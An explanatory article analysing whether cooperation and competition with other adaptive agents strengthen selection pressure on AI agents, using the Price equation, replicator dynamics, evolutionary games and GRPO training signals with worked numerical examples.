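# How cooperation and competition with other adaptive agents intensify selection pressure on AI agents

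## What selection pressure on an AI agent is and how its strength is measured

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal through a series of its own actions. Some agents play games or trade shares, while others consist of a large language model with access to a browser, a code editor or a company's files. Their behaviour develops gradually as training repeatedly adjusts them, developers keep the versions that perform well, and users stay with a product or leave it. Selection pressure is anything in this process that makes some behaviours or traits more likely than others to persist, spread or grow stronger.

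AI agents increasingly deal with other agents, which may also be changing. An agent is adaptive if its behaviour changes in response to results, through learning, evolution or redesign, and fixed if it follows the same rules whatever happens. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that selection pressures on AI agents could become stronger through interaction with other adaptive agents, "especially if there is a need to cooperate or compete".

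### Where the claim comes from

The suggestion takes up one sentence of a long report from the Cooperative AI Foundation and cites no evidence. An analogy follows it: pressures specific to life among other humans arguably help explain why people care for their young and have language. The report has 44 authors, including researchers at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and many universities, but according to a note on the title page, being an author does not mean endorsing every claim. It is safest to treat the suggestion as a hypothesis.

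Before the report, *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) argued that other agents keep a learner supplied with fresh data because they keep changing the world it learns from. The two works are not independent, since Joel Leibo is an author of both. An earlier, more informal essay, *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, argues that in human evolution, competition between people set them challenges that were never far too easy or far too hard, and the usefulness of cooperation led to language.

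Game theorists classify cooperative and competitive situations by how the players' interests align. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain equals the other's loss. In a common-interest game, all players rank the outcomes identically, like two robots whose only task is to carry a table through a door together. Two agents that both want a prize only one can win do not have a common interest, even though their goals could be described in the same words. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, and Hammond and colleagues place the vast majority of real-world interactions in this category. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. For example, everyone driving on the left is a Nash equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right.

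### What does the selecting

The most obvious source of selection for today's most powerful systems is gradient descent. An agent's behaviour depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers. The training algorithm calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would improve the agent's score, makes those changes, and repeats. In reinforcement learning, where the agent learns by trial and error, the score is a reward for what the agent did, and behaviour that received a high reward becomes more likely.

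In evolutionary search, a program scores a population of candidates, discards the worst and makes altered copies of the best, which requires no gradient. The candidates can be whole agents, pieces of software or prompts, the written instructions that steer a language model. Evolving prompts can change an agent's behaviour quickly because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

Developers and users also select among AI agents by replacing those that disappoint them. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models an extreme version of this selection, in which AI systems design their own successors. Humans do not control which successors a system proposes, but they decide how much computing power each one gets. This allocation is the model's equivalent of reproductive success in biology.

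Gradient descent is better described as a selection pressure than as the development of a single organism, for a mathematical reason given below. Hammond and colleagues use both descriptions. They call gradient descent the most salient selection pressure of all, but they also liken it to an organism's development, and liken the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to evolution proper. Taken literally, that comparison would exclude gradient descent from selection, because a growing organism is not a population.

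A footnote also distinguishes competitive pressure from selection pressure. Competitive pressure can exist where nothing is able to adapt. For example, two trading programs with frozen rules might chase the same bargains, with one losing money every day. The losing program is under intense competitive pressure, but if nobody retrains it, replaces it or cuts its budget, its behaviour stays the same and there is no selection. Selection pressure can also be strong without competitors, as when a model practises arithmetic by itself.

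The claim that adapting opponents intensify selection pressure is hard to test because a learner that improves quickly against a strong, adapting opponent may do so only because the opponent is strong. To isolate the effect of the opponent's adaptation, an experimenter needs to compare the learner's progress with its progress against fixed opponents that are about as hard to beat.

### The Price equation

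A claim about the strength of selection needs a measure of it. The usual one comes from George Price, a former Manhattan Project chemist who took up evolutionary theory in London and published his equation in 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives a plain derivation. In its simplest form the equation reads:

change in the average trait = Cov(fitness, trait) / average fitness

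Fitness is the quantity that determines how much a behaviour is reinforced or copied. Cov stands for covariance, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. Each individual's difference from the average on one quantity is multiplied by its difference from the average on the other, and the covariance is the average of these products.

Suppose two of four agents have a habit of checking their work, and two don't. The trait's value is 1 for agents with the habit and 0 for those without it. Agents with the habit each leave two copies of themselves, so their fitness is 2, while the others each leave one, so their fitness is 1. The average trait value is 0.5 and the average fitness is 1.5. Each agent is either 0.5 above average on both measures or 0.5 below average on both, so the covariance is 0.25. Dividing the covariance by the average fitness gives a change of 0.17 in the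 average trait value. Counting the agents confirms this, since four of the six in the next generation have the habit, which raises its share from 0.50 to 0.67.

If every agent's fitness rises by 8, as if all four had a large guaranteed income, the covariance is still 0.25, but the average fitness becomes 9.5 and the change falls to about 0.03. The absolute gap between the agents stays the same, but the relative gap shrinks: the fitter agents now produce about 11% more copies than the others, instead of twice as many.

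Gardner points out that the covariance is the product of the slope of fitness against the trait (how much extra fitness goes with each unit of the trait) and the variance of the trait (how much the individuals differ in it). Selection therefore gets stronger when the trait brings more fitness, when the population varies more, or when the fitness that everyone gets regardless of the trait is lower. As selection spreads a trait through nearly the whole population, it removes the variation it works on and so becomes weaker. If 99 agents in 100 already have the checking habit, and it still doubles their fitness, one round of selection raises its share by only half a percentage point.

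If the trait is fitness itself, the equation becomes a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem, which Harris writes out: average fitness rises by the variance in fitness divided by average fitness. In the four-agent example, average fitness rises from 1.5 to 1.67. This holds only if copies resemble their originals. The full Price equation has a second term, for transmission, which covers systematic differences between parents and offspring. Harris shows that this term can outweigh the first in systems that redesign themselves. In the simplest counterexample to rising fitness, which the mathematics allows, each program designs exactly one successor and each successor is less fit than the last.

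The equation is an identity, true by definition, and does not predict anything. Some critics have compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison and replies that a child learning football needs exactly that answer. On this view, the equation is valuable because it defines selection without assuming genes, organisms or any particular mechanism of inheritance.

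Under this definition, a covariance counts as selection only if fitness is a growth factor, one that turns each type's share before the step into its share afterwards. This requirement is a formal counterpart of the distinction between competitive pressure and selection pressure. The two frozen trading programs differ in their rules and in their profits, so rules and profits covary. But there is no selection to measure, because the profits do not affect how common each rule is.

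### Training as selection

Most training runs update a single model, but the Price equation, which describes populations, can still be applied by treating the model's possible behaviors as the population. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) does this for language models. Each pair of a prompt and a possible response is a member of the population, and its probability under the model is its share. An update raises some probabilities and lowers others, and the ratio of a pair's new probability to its old one is its fitness. The Price equation follows from these definitions in a few lines.

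There is a closely related result about the update itself. Reinforcement learning on language models mostly relies on the policy gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters so as to raise the expected reward. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that it is a covariance. The steps are short:

- Every response has a score, which is the direction in parameter space that makes that response more likely (formally, the gradient of its log-probability).
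- The policy gradient is the average, over the model's own responses, of reward times score.
- Probabilities sum to one, so making one response more likely makes others less likely. Averaged over the model's own responses, the score is therefore zero.
- When one of two quantities averages zero, the average of their product is their covariance. Hence the policy gradient equals Cov(reward, score).

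In a simple example, a model has one parameter, the log-odds of giving response A instead of response B, and currently gives each response half the time. The score is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If A earns a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the policy gradient is 0.25, the same covariance as in the four-agent example. The mathematical reason for counting gradient descent on a reward as selection is that it reweights a population of possible behaviours according to how well each one does.

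The two cases part ways when everyone gets a bonus. Add 8 to both rewards and the policy gradient is still 0.25, since there is no average fitness to divide by. A bonus that cut the evolutionary change to less than a sixth has no effect on the expected update. (Practical systems complicate this. The software that generates responses often differs slightly from the model in training, and engineers correct for the difference with weights that they then cap. Han and Hu show that capping breaks the invariance unless the algorithm estimates the covariance explicitly.)

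Other algorithms rescale the pressure differently. In GRPO, a common method for training language models, the model answers the same prompt several times, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 1, 2 and 2 then produce practically the same pressure as rewards of 1, 1, 1.1 and 1.1, and identical rewards produce none. Much of the strength of selection in training therefore depends on the designer's choice of algorithm, whichever agents the model competes against.

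Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the parallel to natural selection, Bayesian updating and most of the standard training algorithms. In a population of models with slightly different parameters, as the differences shrink towards zero, the slope of fitness against each parameter becomes an ordinary gradient. The algorithm's rule for setting step sizes then replaces the variance in determining how far the population can move. The match is even closer in simple choice problems. According to *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022), the natural policy gradient changes action probabilities on average by the replicator equation of evolutionary biology, plus a smaller correction from noise. In the replicator equation, a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average.

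This justifies analysing training as selection and using the same measure for training and natural selection. It does not show that findings from biology apply to training, because Frank's law, like the Price equation it is based on, divides change into parts without identifying its causes.

### Three meanings of "stronger"

Hammond and colleagues do not specify what it means for selection pressure to grow stronger. It could mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

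In the most literal sense, selection pressure intensifies when the average trait moves further in a single update or generation than it would have with fixed partners or opponents. The Price equation measures this change directly. Evolutionary game theorists often include selection strength in their models as a parameter β, the intensity of selection, which sets how strongly a difference in payoff changes the chance of copying.

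Other agents can also make selection pressure last longer. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning agents in small, unchanging worlds settle into repeating the same actions in the same states, so they generate no new data and learning stagnates. Other agents can prevent this by changing what works, although Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think that arms races alone eventually stall in two-player zero-sum games. Language models may have a similar problem. In theory, how quickly a model's outputs lose variety depends on the covariance between how likely a token (a word or part of one) already is and how much better than average its result turns out. If the likely tokens are also the good ones, training narrows the range. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports only weak correlations between that covariance and the measured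 loss of variety, possibly because the theory assumes a simpler optimiser than the one in use. Selection certainly exhausts its variation in the four-agent case, but how fast it does so in a large model is much less clear.

Finally, selection pressure can act on more traits. *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* suggests that when other agents are present, agents learn skills with no direct connection to their task because those skills help them compete or cooperate. However, training changes unrewarded traits even when no other agent is present. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. Each prompt also contained a suggested answer. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. When they were right a quarter of the time, which is chance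 level with four options, the model did not learn to defer to them. In a second experiment, they tracked 15 internal features of another model as it trained on word problems. Features associated with high reward at the start generally became more active, and those associated with low reward became less active. The changes implied by the Price equation correlated at 0.98 with the measured changes.

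They call such traits hitchhikers, and compare them with the floppy ears and spotted coats that appeared in Dmitry Belyaev's foxes when he bred them only for tameness. The 0.98 shows that the equation accounts well for changes that have already happened. The equation can't forecast them, because the calculation needs the model from both before and after each update. The experiments also set a baseline for the claim that other adaptive agents intensify selection pressure. Supporting that claim would require showing that multi-agent training produces traits that the same learner, with the same reward, does not acquire alone or against opponents that stay the same, and not just that many traits changed.

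## When an agent's success depends on what the others do

In a population of adaptive agents, every agent is part of the environment in which the others learn. As the agents change their behaviour, they also change how well each behaviour pays. Evolutionary game theorists study selection under these conditions with the replicator equation:

rate of change of a strategy's share = share × (strategy's payoff − average payoff)

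The payoff is what the strategy earns on average against the current population. If there are only two strategies, A and B, and a share x of the population plays A, the equation becomes:

rate of change of x = x(1 − x) × (A's payoff − B's payoff)

The factor x(1 − x) measures how mixed the population is. It peaks at 0.25 when half the agents play A and approaches zero when nearly all play the same strategy. The whole right-hand side is the covariance from the Price equation, with playing A as the trait and payoff as fitness.

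### Fixed and frequency-dependent payoffs

Suppose strategy A earns 2 and strategy B earns 1, whatever anyone else does. A's share of the population rises slowly while A is rare, fastest when half the population plays it, and slowly again as B dies out. A's advantage stays at 1 throughout, and selection stops only because no variation remains. An agent that learns alone in an unchanging environment is in a similar position.

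Selection is frequency-dependent when the success of a behaviour depends on how common it and its rivals are. The classic example is the Hawk–Dove game, in which two agents contest a prize. A hawk fights for the prize, while a dove gives way to a hawk and shares with another dove. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through a version in which the prize adds 2 to an agent's payoff and an injury subtracts 4. A hawk that meets a dove gets 2 and the dove gets 0. Two doves get 1 each. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning 2 or losing 4, so each gets −1 on average.

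If x is the share of hawks, a hawk earns 2 − 3x on average and a dove earns 1 − x, so the hawks' advantage is 1 − 2x.

| Share of hawks | Hawk's payoff | Dove's payoff | Hawks' advantage | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.072 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.084 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.072 |

At an even mix the population is as varied as it can be, yet selection has stopped, because both strategies now earn the same.

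This poses a problem for the hypothesis of Hammond and colleagues. If a single learner joins a population fixed at one hawk in ten, fighting always has an advantage of 0.8, so the learner ends up fighting every time. If the other agents learn too, the advantage shrinks as hawks spread and disappears once they make up half the population. In this game, adaptation by the other agents weakens selection for fighting.

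The balance is also hard to upset. Suppose the resident agents all play hawk half the time, and a few newcomers always play hawk. The newcomers earn an average of 0.5 against residents, the same as residents earn against one another. But newcomers get −1 each when they meet one another, while a resident who meets a newcomer gets −0.5 on average, so the newcomers fall behind as they spread. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if it resists every small invasion of this kind.

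In the stable population, everyone earns 0.5, half of what they would earn in a population of doves. The stable share of hawks is the prize divided by the cost of injury, so doubling the cost to 8 would reduce that share from half to a quarter. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a designer who wants less aggression from self-interested agents in such a contest has to change the environment rather than the learning algorithm.

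With other payoffs, the effect reverses. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or each settle for a hare alone, so cooperating is better only if the partner cooperates too. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, use a version in which each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 1. The cooperators' advantage is then 2x − 1, where x is their share of the population. If the rest of the population is fixed at 60% cooperators, a learner's advantage from cooperating stays at 0.2. If everyone is learning, the advantage grows as cooperation spreads, reaching 0.8 when 90% cooperate. The other agents' adaptation therefore intensifies selection, at least until defectors become too rare for it to matter. If the population had started at 40% cooperators, the same feedback would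 have driven cooperation out.

In rock–paper–scissors, the strategy that selection favours keeps changing. If a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the average payoff is always zero, so each strategy's growth rate is the share of the strategy it beats minus the share of the one that beats it. Starting from 40% rock, 35% paper and 25% scissors, paper grows at a rate of 0.15, while rock shrinks at 0.10 and scissors at 0.05. The spread of paper then favours scissors, which later favours rock, and so on. The three growth rates always add up to zero, which keeps the product of the three shares constant. The population therefore moves round a closed loop and never reaches the balance point of one third each. Garrido-Merchán simulated the equation in fifty thousand small steps from this starting point. The product stayed very close to 0.035, and rock's share ended at 0.419, near its starting value.

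The average reward stays at zero even while the strategies are still changing, so an engineer who logged only that might conclude that learning had finished. A better check is exploitability, the amount an opponent could gain by playing the best response to the current mix. At the starting point, an opponent who always played paper would win an average of 0.15 per game, while at the balance point no strategy would win anything on average. Trained agents can cycle through strategies in a similar way.

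Depending on the payoffs, frequency dependence can thus end selection while plenty of variation remains, strengthen it for a time, or keep it going forever. Even selection that never ends may not improve the agents. In rock–paper–scissors, agents are under constant pressure to change but keep returning to the same strategies.

### A single learner as a population

The replicator equation also describes individual learners, with action probabilities in place of population shares. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved this in 1997 for Cross learning, a simple model of trial and error. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) credits them with finding a mathematical foundation that reinforcement learning and evolutionary game theory share.

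A Cross learner makes an action more likely each time it takes that action, in proportion to the payoff, which must lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the learner chooses between A and B, and currently picks A with probability p. After playing A, it raises p by step size × payoff × (1 − p). After playing B, it lowers p by step size × payoff × p. Since it plays A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, the average change in p is:

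step size × p(1 − p) × (A's payoff − B's payoff)

This is the replicator equation for two strategies, multiplied by a step size. For example, suppose a learner plays each action half the time, with a step size of 0.1 and payoffs of 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. Playing A raises p from 0.50 to 0.54, and playing B lowers it to 0.48. The average is 0.51, which matches the equation.

An individual learner fluctuates around this average. The theorem states that these fluctuations cancel out over any fixed stretch of time as the step size shrinks towards zero. With realistic step sizes, chance can lead a learner to settle on a single action. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) notes that a Cross learner's policy stays the same once the probability of an action reaches 0 or 1. Selection then has no variation to act on, as in a population with only one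 surviving strategy.

Modern systems don't use Cross learning, and the algorithms they do use match the replicator equation less closely. A typical agent assigns each action a number called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and training adjusts the logits by following the policy gradient. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill et al., 2019) compares this procedure with the replicator equation. A learner that follows the replicator equation changes each logit in proportion to the action's payoff minus the average payoff. Softmax policy gradient also multiplies that change by the action's current probability.

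The extra factor makes rare actions slow to recover. With two actions, the replicator equation changes one action's probability, p, at a rate of p(1 − p) times the payoff difference. For softmax policy gradient, the rate is twice the square of p(1 − p), times the payoff difference. When both actions are equally likely, policy gradient moves at half the speed of the replicator equation. When the better action has a probability of 1%, policy gradient is about fifty times slower.

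How quickly an agent can change its behavior matters most when other agents change what works. Hennes and colleagues tested this with matching pennies, in which the learner wins by choosing the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The researchers measured regret, the gap between the learner's total reward and what it would have earned from the best single action throughout. Hedge, an algorithm that becomes the replicator equation in continuous time, had nearly the same small regret however long the game lasted. The regret of softmax policy gradient grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, even with its step size tuned for each game length. When a third action that always lost was added, its regret grew in direct proportion to the number of rounds. By the time the opponent switched, the policy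 gradient learner had made tails so unlikely that good results from tails barely changed its behavior. The opponent followed a fixed schedule, so the delay came entirely from the learner's algorithm.

Their remedy, neural replicator dynamics, is a one-line change that leaves out the gradient through the softmax. It adapted faster than policy gradient in their experiments with simplified poker and the card game Goofspiel, but its updates are noisier when an agent sees only the result of the action it took. Such an agent has to give more weight to results from actions it rarely takes, and *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this correction cancels out in softmax policy gradient but remains in the replicator version.

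*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the same mismatch for ordinary gradient ascent on a mixture of policies. The natural gradient avoids it. Different learning rules can therefore put two agents under very different selection pressure, even when they face the same adapting opponent and payoffs.

### The intensity of selection

The replicator equation assumes a population so large that luck averages out. In a small population, a poor strategy sometimes spreads by accident. Models of small populations therefore include the intensity of selection, β, which sets how much payoffs count relative to chance. The review *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) describes several of these models, including some based on birth and death and some based on copying.

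A common choice is the Fermi rule, which borrows a formula from statistical physics. One agent compares its payoff with that of another, chosen at random, and copies the other's strategy with this probability:

1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff difference))

The payoff difference is the other agent's payoff minus that of the agent deciding whether to copy it. If β, the strength of selection, is 0, the agent copies with probability 0.5 whatever the difference. For a payoff difference of 1, the probability is 0.52 when β is 0.1, 0.73 when β is 1, and almost 1 when β is 10. The agent sometimes copies one that did worse, and does so more often when β is low. In physics, β corresponds to the inverse of temperature, so weak selection is like a hot gas in which particles move almost at random.

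Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco show that in a very large population with a small β, the Fermi rule produces the replicator equation multiplied by β/2. While β stays small, increasing it makes the population follow the same path faster.

β matters more in small populations, as their simulations with 20 agents show. One of their games, the Snowdrift Game, is the Hawk–Dove game above with 2 added to every payoff, which makes no difference under the Fermi rule. In an infinite population, hawks and doves would coexist. In a finite one without mutation, one of them has to die out eventually. At β = 0.05, doves take over the population about 15% of the time, almost regardless of whether they start as a quarter or three quarters of it. At β = 0.1 their chance is about 2%.

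The reason is a small asymmetry. Agents don't play against themselves, which moves the balance point from ten doves to nine. Stronger selection holds the population closer to that point, often for a very long time, and when chance finally carries it away, it usually goes to the nearer end, where everyone is a hawk. (These values of β look small because the agents add up their payoffs from 19 opponents. With average payoffs, a β of 0.1 would become 1.9.)

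With two strategies and pairwise games, raising the selection intensity β never changes which strategy is more common in the long run, at least when mutations are rare. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* (Wu, García and colleagues, 2013) shows that it can with three or more strategies. In one of the paper's examples, cooperators pay into a shared pot, free-riders take from it without paying in, and punishers pay in and also pay to fine the free-riders. Punishers are the most common type under weak selection, but free-riders overtake them at moderate intensities. Wu and colleagues also generated three-strategy games with random payoffs. In about a quarter of them, the ranking of the strategies changed at least once as β increased, and such changes became more frequent when they added strategies. The ranking at intermediate intensities can differ even when weak and strong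 selection produce the same one.

Stronger selection therefore doesn't simply produce more of whatever weak selection favours. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* reports a similar effect in simulated agents that play a prisoner's dilemma and can change partners. Weakening selection, by lowering the parameter β, made it easier for cooperators to displace defectors because it helped less successful agents survive.

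### Measuring β in people

*Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010) estimated β from an experiment with 400 students. The students played a prisoner's dilemma for small sums of money in groups of 16, and each student had four neighbours on a virtual grid. After every round they saw what their neighbours had done and earned. The researchers then measured how often players switched strategies, depending on how much more or less than them the most successful neighbour using the other strategy had earned.

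With payoffs measured in euros, the best fit was a β of 1.20, with an uncertainty of 0.25. On this estimate, players copied a neighbour who had earned 40 cents more about 62% of the time, and one who had earned a euro more about 77% of the time. This is too strong for theories of weak selection to apply reliably, though it is still far from always imitating the best performer. Players also switched strategy for no visible reason much more often than most models assume. Even when all four neighbours were doing the same as they were, cooperators switched more than a quarter of the time, and defectors exactly a quarter of the time.

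The students may not have been imitating anyone. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the same data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* and pointed out that defection almost always earned the most, so anyone who defected appeared to be copying the best neighbour. When they shuffled the neighbourhoods at random, which makes real imitation impossible, they found nearly as much apparent imitation as before, though the small difference was statistically significant. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) argue in *Do people imitate when making decisions?* that researchers have offered little or no evidence that people in such games copy more successful players. The figure of 1.20 is best read as a summary of how switching varied with payoffs in this experiment, not as an explanation of why the students switched.

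### What β would be for AI agents

Hammond and colleagues suggest that the intensity of selection on AI agents could describe how quickly agents take up their peers' successful behaviour, how quickly users adopt or drop an agent, or how quickly developers replace it. They add that researchers can measure this intensity, though a value usually applies only to one population and one setting.

Studies of language models have mostly assumed a value for β. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who could copy one another's choice of AI model and whether to instruct it to act selfishly or for the group. They set β to 1 and scaled payoffs to run from 0 to 1, so a user with the lowest possible payoff would copy one with the highest only 73% of the time. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) also uses a β of 1 to model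 selection among language models, but applies it to unscaled game payoffs, so the same number gives a different strength of selection. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) avoids choosing a value by using the replicator equation. It measures how three types of agent built on the model Kimi-K2 perform against one another, then calculates which types would spread. All three studies take payoffs from real games between models or the programs they wrote, but assume the rule by which success spreads.

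In training, the closest equivalents to β are settings that engineers choose. In Q-learning, an agent estimates the value of each action and prefers those with higher estimates. A temperature setting controls how often it tries the others. Garrido-Merchán gives the equation for a version that updates all its estimates at once. It is the replicator equation divided by the temperature, plus a term that pushes all actions towards equal probability, as mutation does in a population. A low temperature therefore acts like a high β. Unlike a Cross learner, this agent never loses an action completely, so it can start using the action more often again if the other agents make it worthwhile.

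### Does interaction raise β?

Other adaptive agents could intensify selection by changing β or by changing the payoff differences that β multiplies. In the models above, only the payoff differences can change. In Hawk–Dove, the hawks' advantage varies between 1 and −1 as the population changes, while β stays fixed. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco mention that β might itself change during evolution, but they don't explore the idea.

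The two routes are hard to tell apart from the outside. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) points out that multiplying every payoff by a number has exactly the same effect under the Fermi rule as multiplying β by that number. If users began abandoning weaker assistants faster after the assistants started negotiating with one another, the users might have become more sensitive to performance, or the gaps in performance might have widened. To find out which, a researcher would have to measure the payoffs separately and fit β before and after the change.

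Grujić and colleagues compared groups of students who kept the same neighbours throughout with groups whose neighbours changed every round. The fitted intensity of selection, β, did not differ significantly between them. But students in both conditions were interacting with adaptive partners, so the result doesn't rule out a difference between people who interact and people who work alone.

The models support an effect of interaction on payoff differences much more firmly than an effect on β. Interaction could also raise β for AI agents, though this is speculation. When two companies' agents bid against each other, for instance, each company sees directly whether it won, and it may replace a losing agent sooner than one whose weaknesses show up only in a report.

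The size of a payoff can change a language model's behaviour without any selection. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five commercial models play 10,000 repeated prisoner's dilemmas and multiplied all the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. The models' rates of cooperation shifted substantially, often in opposite directions, even though this scaling does not in theory change the best way to play. At the smallest stakes, all five cooperated more when their instructions described them as selfish than when they described them as cooperative. Nobody retrained or replaced a model between games, so a change in behaviour when interaction raises the stakes is not in itself evidence of stronger selection.

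Larger payoff differences also don't always strengthen selection. Under the Fermi rule with β at 0.1, doubling the payoff difference from 1 to 2 almost doubles the rate at which the better strategy gains on the worse one in a large population. With β at 10, doubling the difference has practically no effect, because agents already copy the better strategy nearly every time. GRPO rescales rewards within each group of attempts, so an opponent that doubles every reward gap between attempts hardly changes the update.

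## How evenly matched opponents keep the training signal alive

An agent that practises a fixed task tends to learn more slowly as it improves, because the outcomes of its attempts vary less. Suppose each attempt earns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the agent succeeds with probability p. The variance of the reward (its average squared difference from the mean) is then p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds 90% of the time, and about 0.01 at 99%.

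The policy gradient is the covariance between reward and score, and a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of the reward therefore limits how strongly training can select for anything. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this standard deviation falls from 0.5 at even odds to about 0.1 at a 99% success rate, and it is zero when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

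Losing the training signal hardly matters when the task is a single arithmetic problem, since an agent that always gets it right has nothing more to learn from it. In a game, though, an agent can beat a weak opponent every time and still play badly.

### Eight attempts at one problem

GRPO trains a model by comparing several attempts at the same problem, often eight. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the group's average, so the group provides no training signal. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of this is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

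| Success rate | Variance of reward | Chance that all eight results match | Average size of update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% | 0.46 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 43% | 0.21 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 92% | 0.03 |

The last column uses a formula from Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, for a model with a single parameter. They show that the update from one group equals the standard deviation of its rewards times the difference between the average score of the successful attempts and that of the failed ones. (A score, as before, is the direction that makes a response more likely.)

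In a group with seven successes and one failure, the average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each success a weight of +0.38 and the failure a weight of −2.65. Averaged over the group, these weights move the model by 0.33 times the difference in scores. With an even split of successes and failures, the factor would be 0.5.

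GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which reduces the effect of a lopsided split but doesn't eliminate it. A seven-to-one split produces an update 66% as large as an even split does. Without the division, the update would be proportional to the variance, and that figure would fall to 44%.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula for uninformative groups to 215,608 maths problems, each of which Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would produce no update. With groups of 64, 17% would still produce none, mostly because the model had solved 7.2% of the problems every time and 4.0% of them never. In a simulation with the same initial spread of difficulty, the share of uninformative groups rose towards 100% as training went on.

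In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), researchers trained a small model only on 190 maths problems that it had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The reward signal vanished, and the updates came mainly from a separate penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

Tasks that are too hard cause the same problem at the start of training. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model answered only 0.08% of school maths problems correctly with one prompt, so 99.4% of groups of eight attempts would contain only failures. Another prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, enough for 80% of groups to provide a training signal.

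Engineers can recover some of the signal without another agent. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects problems of intermediate difficulty as the model trains. A method called DAPO discards groups whose results all match and samples replacements. In the simulation by Bay and Yearick, it learned fastest but required 3.5 times as much sampling. Larger groups also help, but they require more computation. Getting 95% of the update that an unlimited group would give takes 11 attempts on a problem the model solves half the time, and 69 on one it solves 5% or 95% of the time. None of these methods creates new problems, so a model that keeps improving will eventually run short of problems it sometimes fails.

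### Why self-play stays near one half

Self-play avoids the shortage because the opponent improves along with the learner. Suppose the same model plays both sides of a zero-sum game that has no draws, and chance decides who moves first. By symmetry, each side must then win half the time on average, whatever the model's skill level.

The Elo system, which predicts chess results from the difference between two players' ratings, shows how quickly a fixed opponent becomes uninformative. Suppose an agent trains against a frozen copy of itself. Once it has gained 200 points, it should win about 76% of its games, rising to 91% at 400 points and 99% at 800. Ignoring draws, the chance that eight games all end the same way rises from under 1% at the start to 11%, 47% and 92% at those three leads. If the opponent had gained points at the same pace, the chance would have stayed under 1%.

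A series of frozen opponents, each a little stronger than the last, would also keep the matches even, because the variance depends on the opponent's current strength and not on whether it learned to be that strong. The practical advantage of self-play is that it supplies the next opponent automatically, even at levels no other player has reached.

A model can also win half its games even when each game is lopsided. If whoever moves first wins 90% of the time, a model that plays both sides still wins half its games, but most of the variation in its results comes from who moved first. Among games where it moves first, the variance is only 0.09, compared with 0.25 across all games, and the same is true when it moves second. Draws can remove the signal altogether, since evenly matched opponents may draw every game, as two perfect players of noughts and crosses do.

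### An even match without selection

Selection requires results that vary and that depend on something the agent can change. Two people who bet on coin flips will each win about half the time, however long they play, but neither will get better at it because nothing they do changes their odds.

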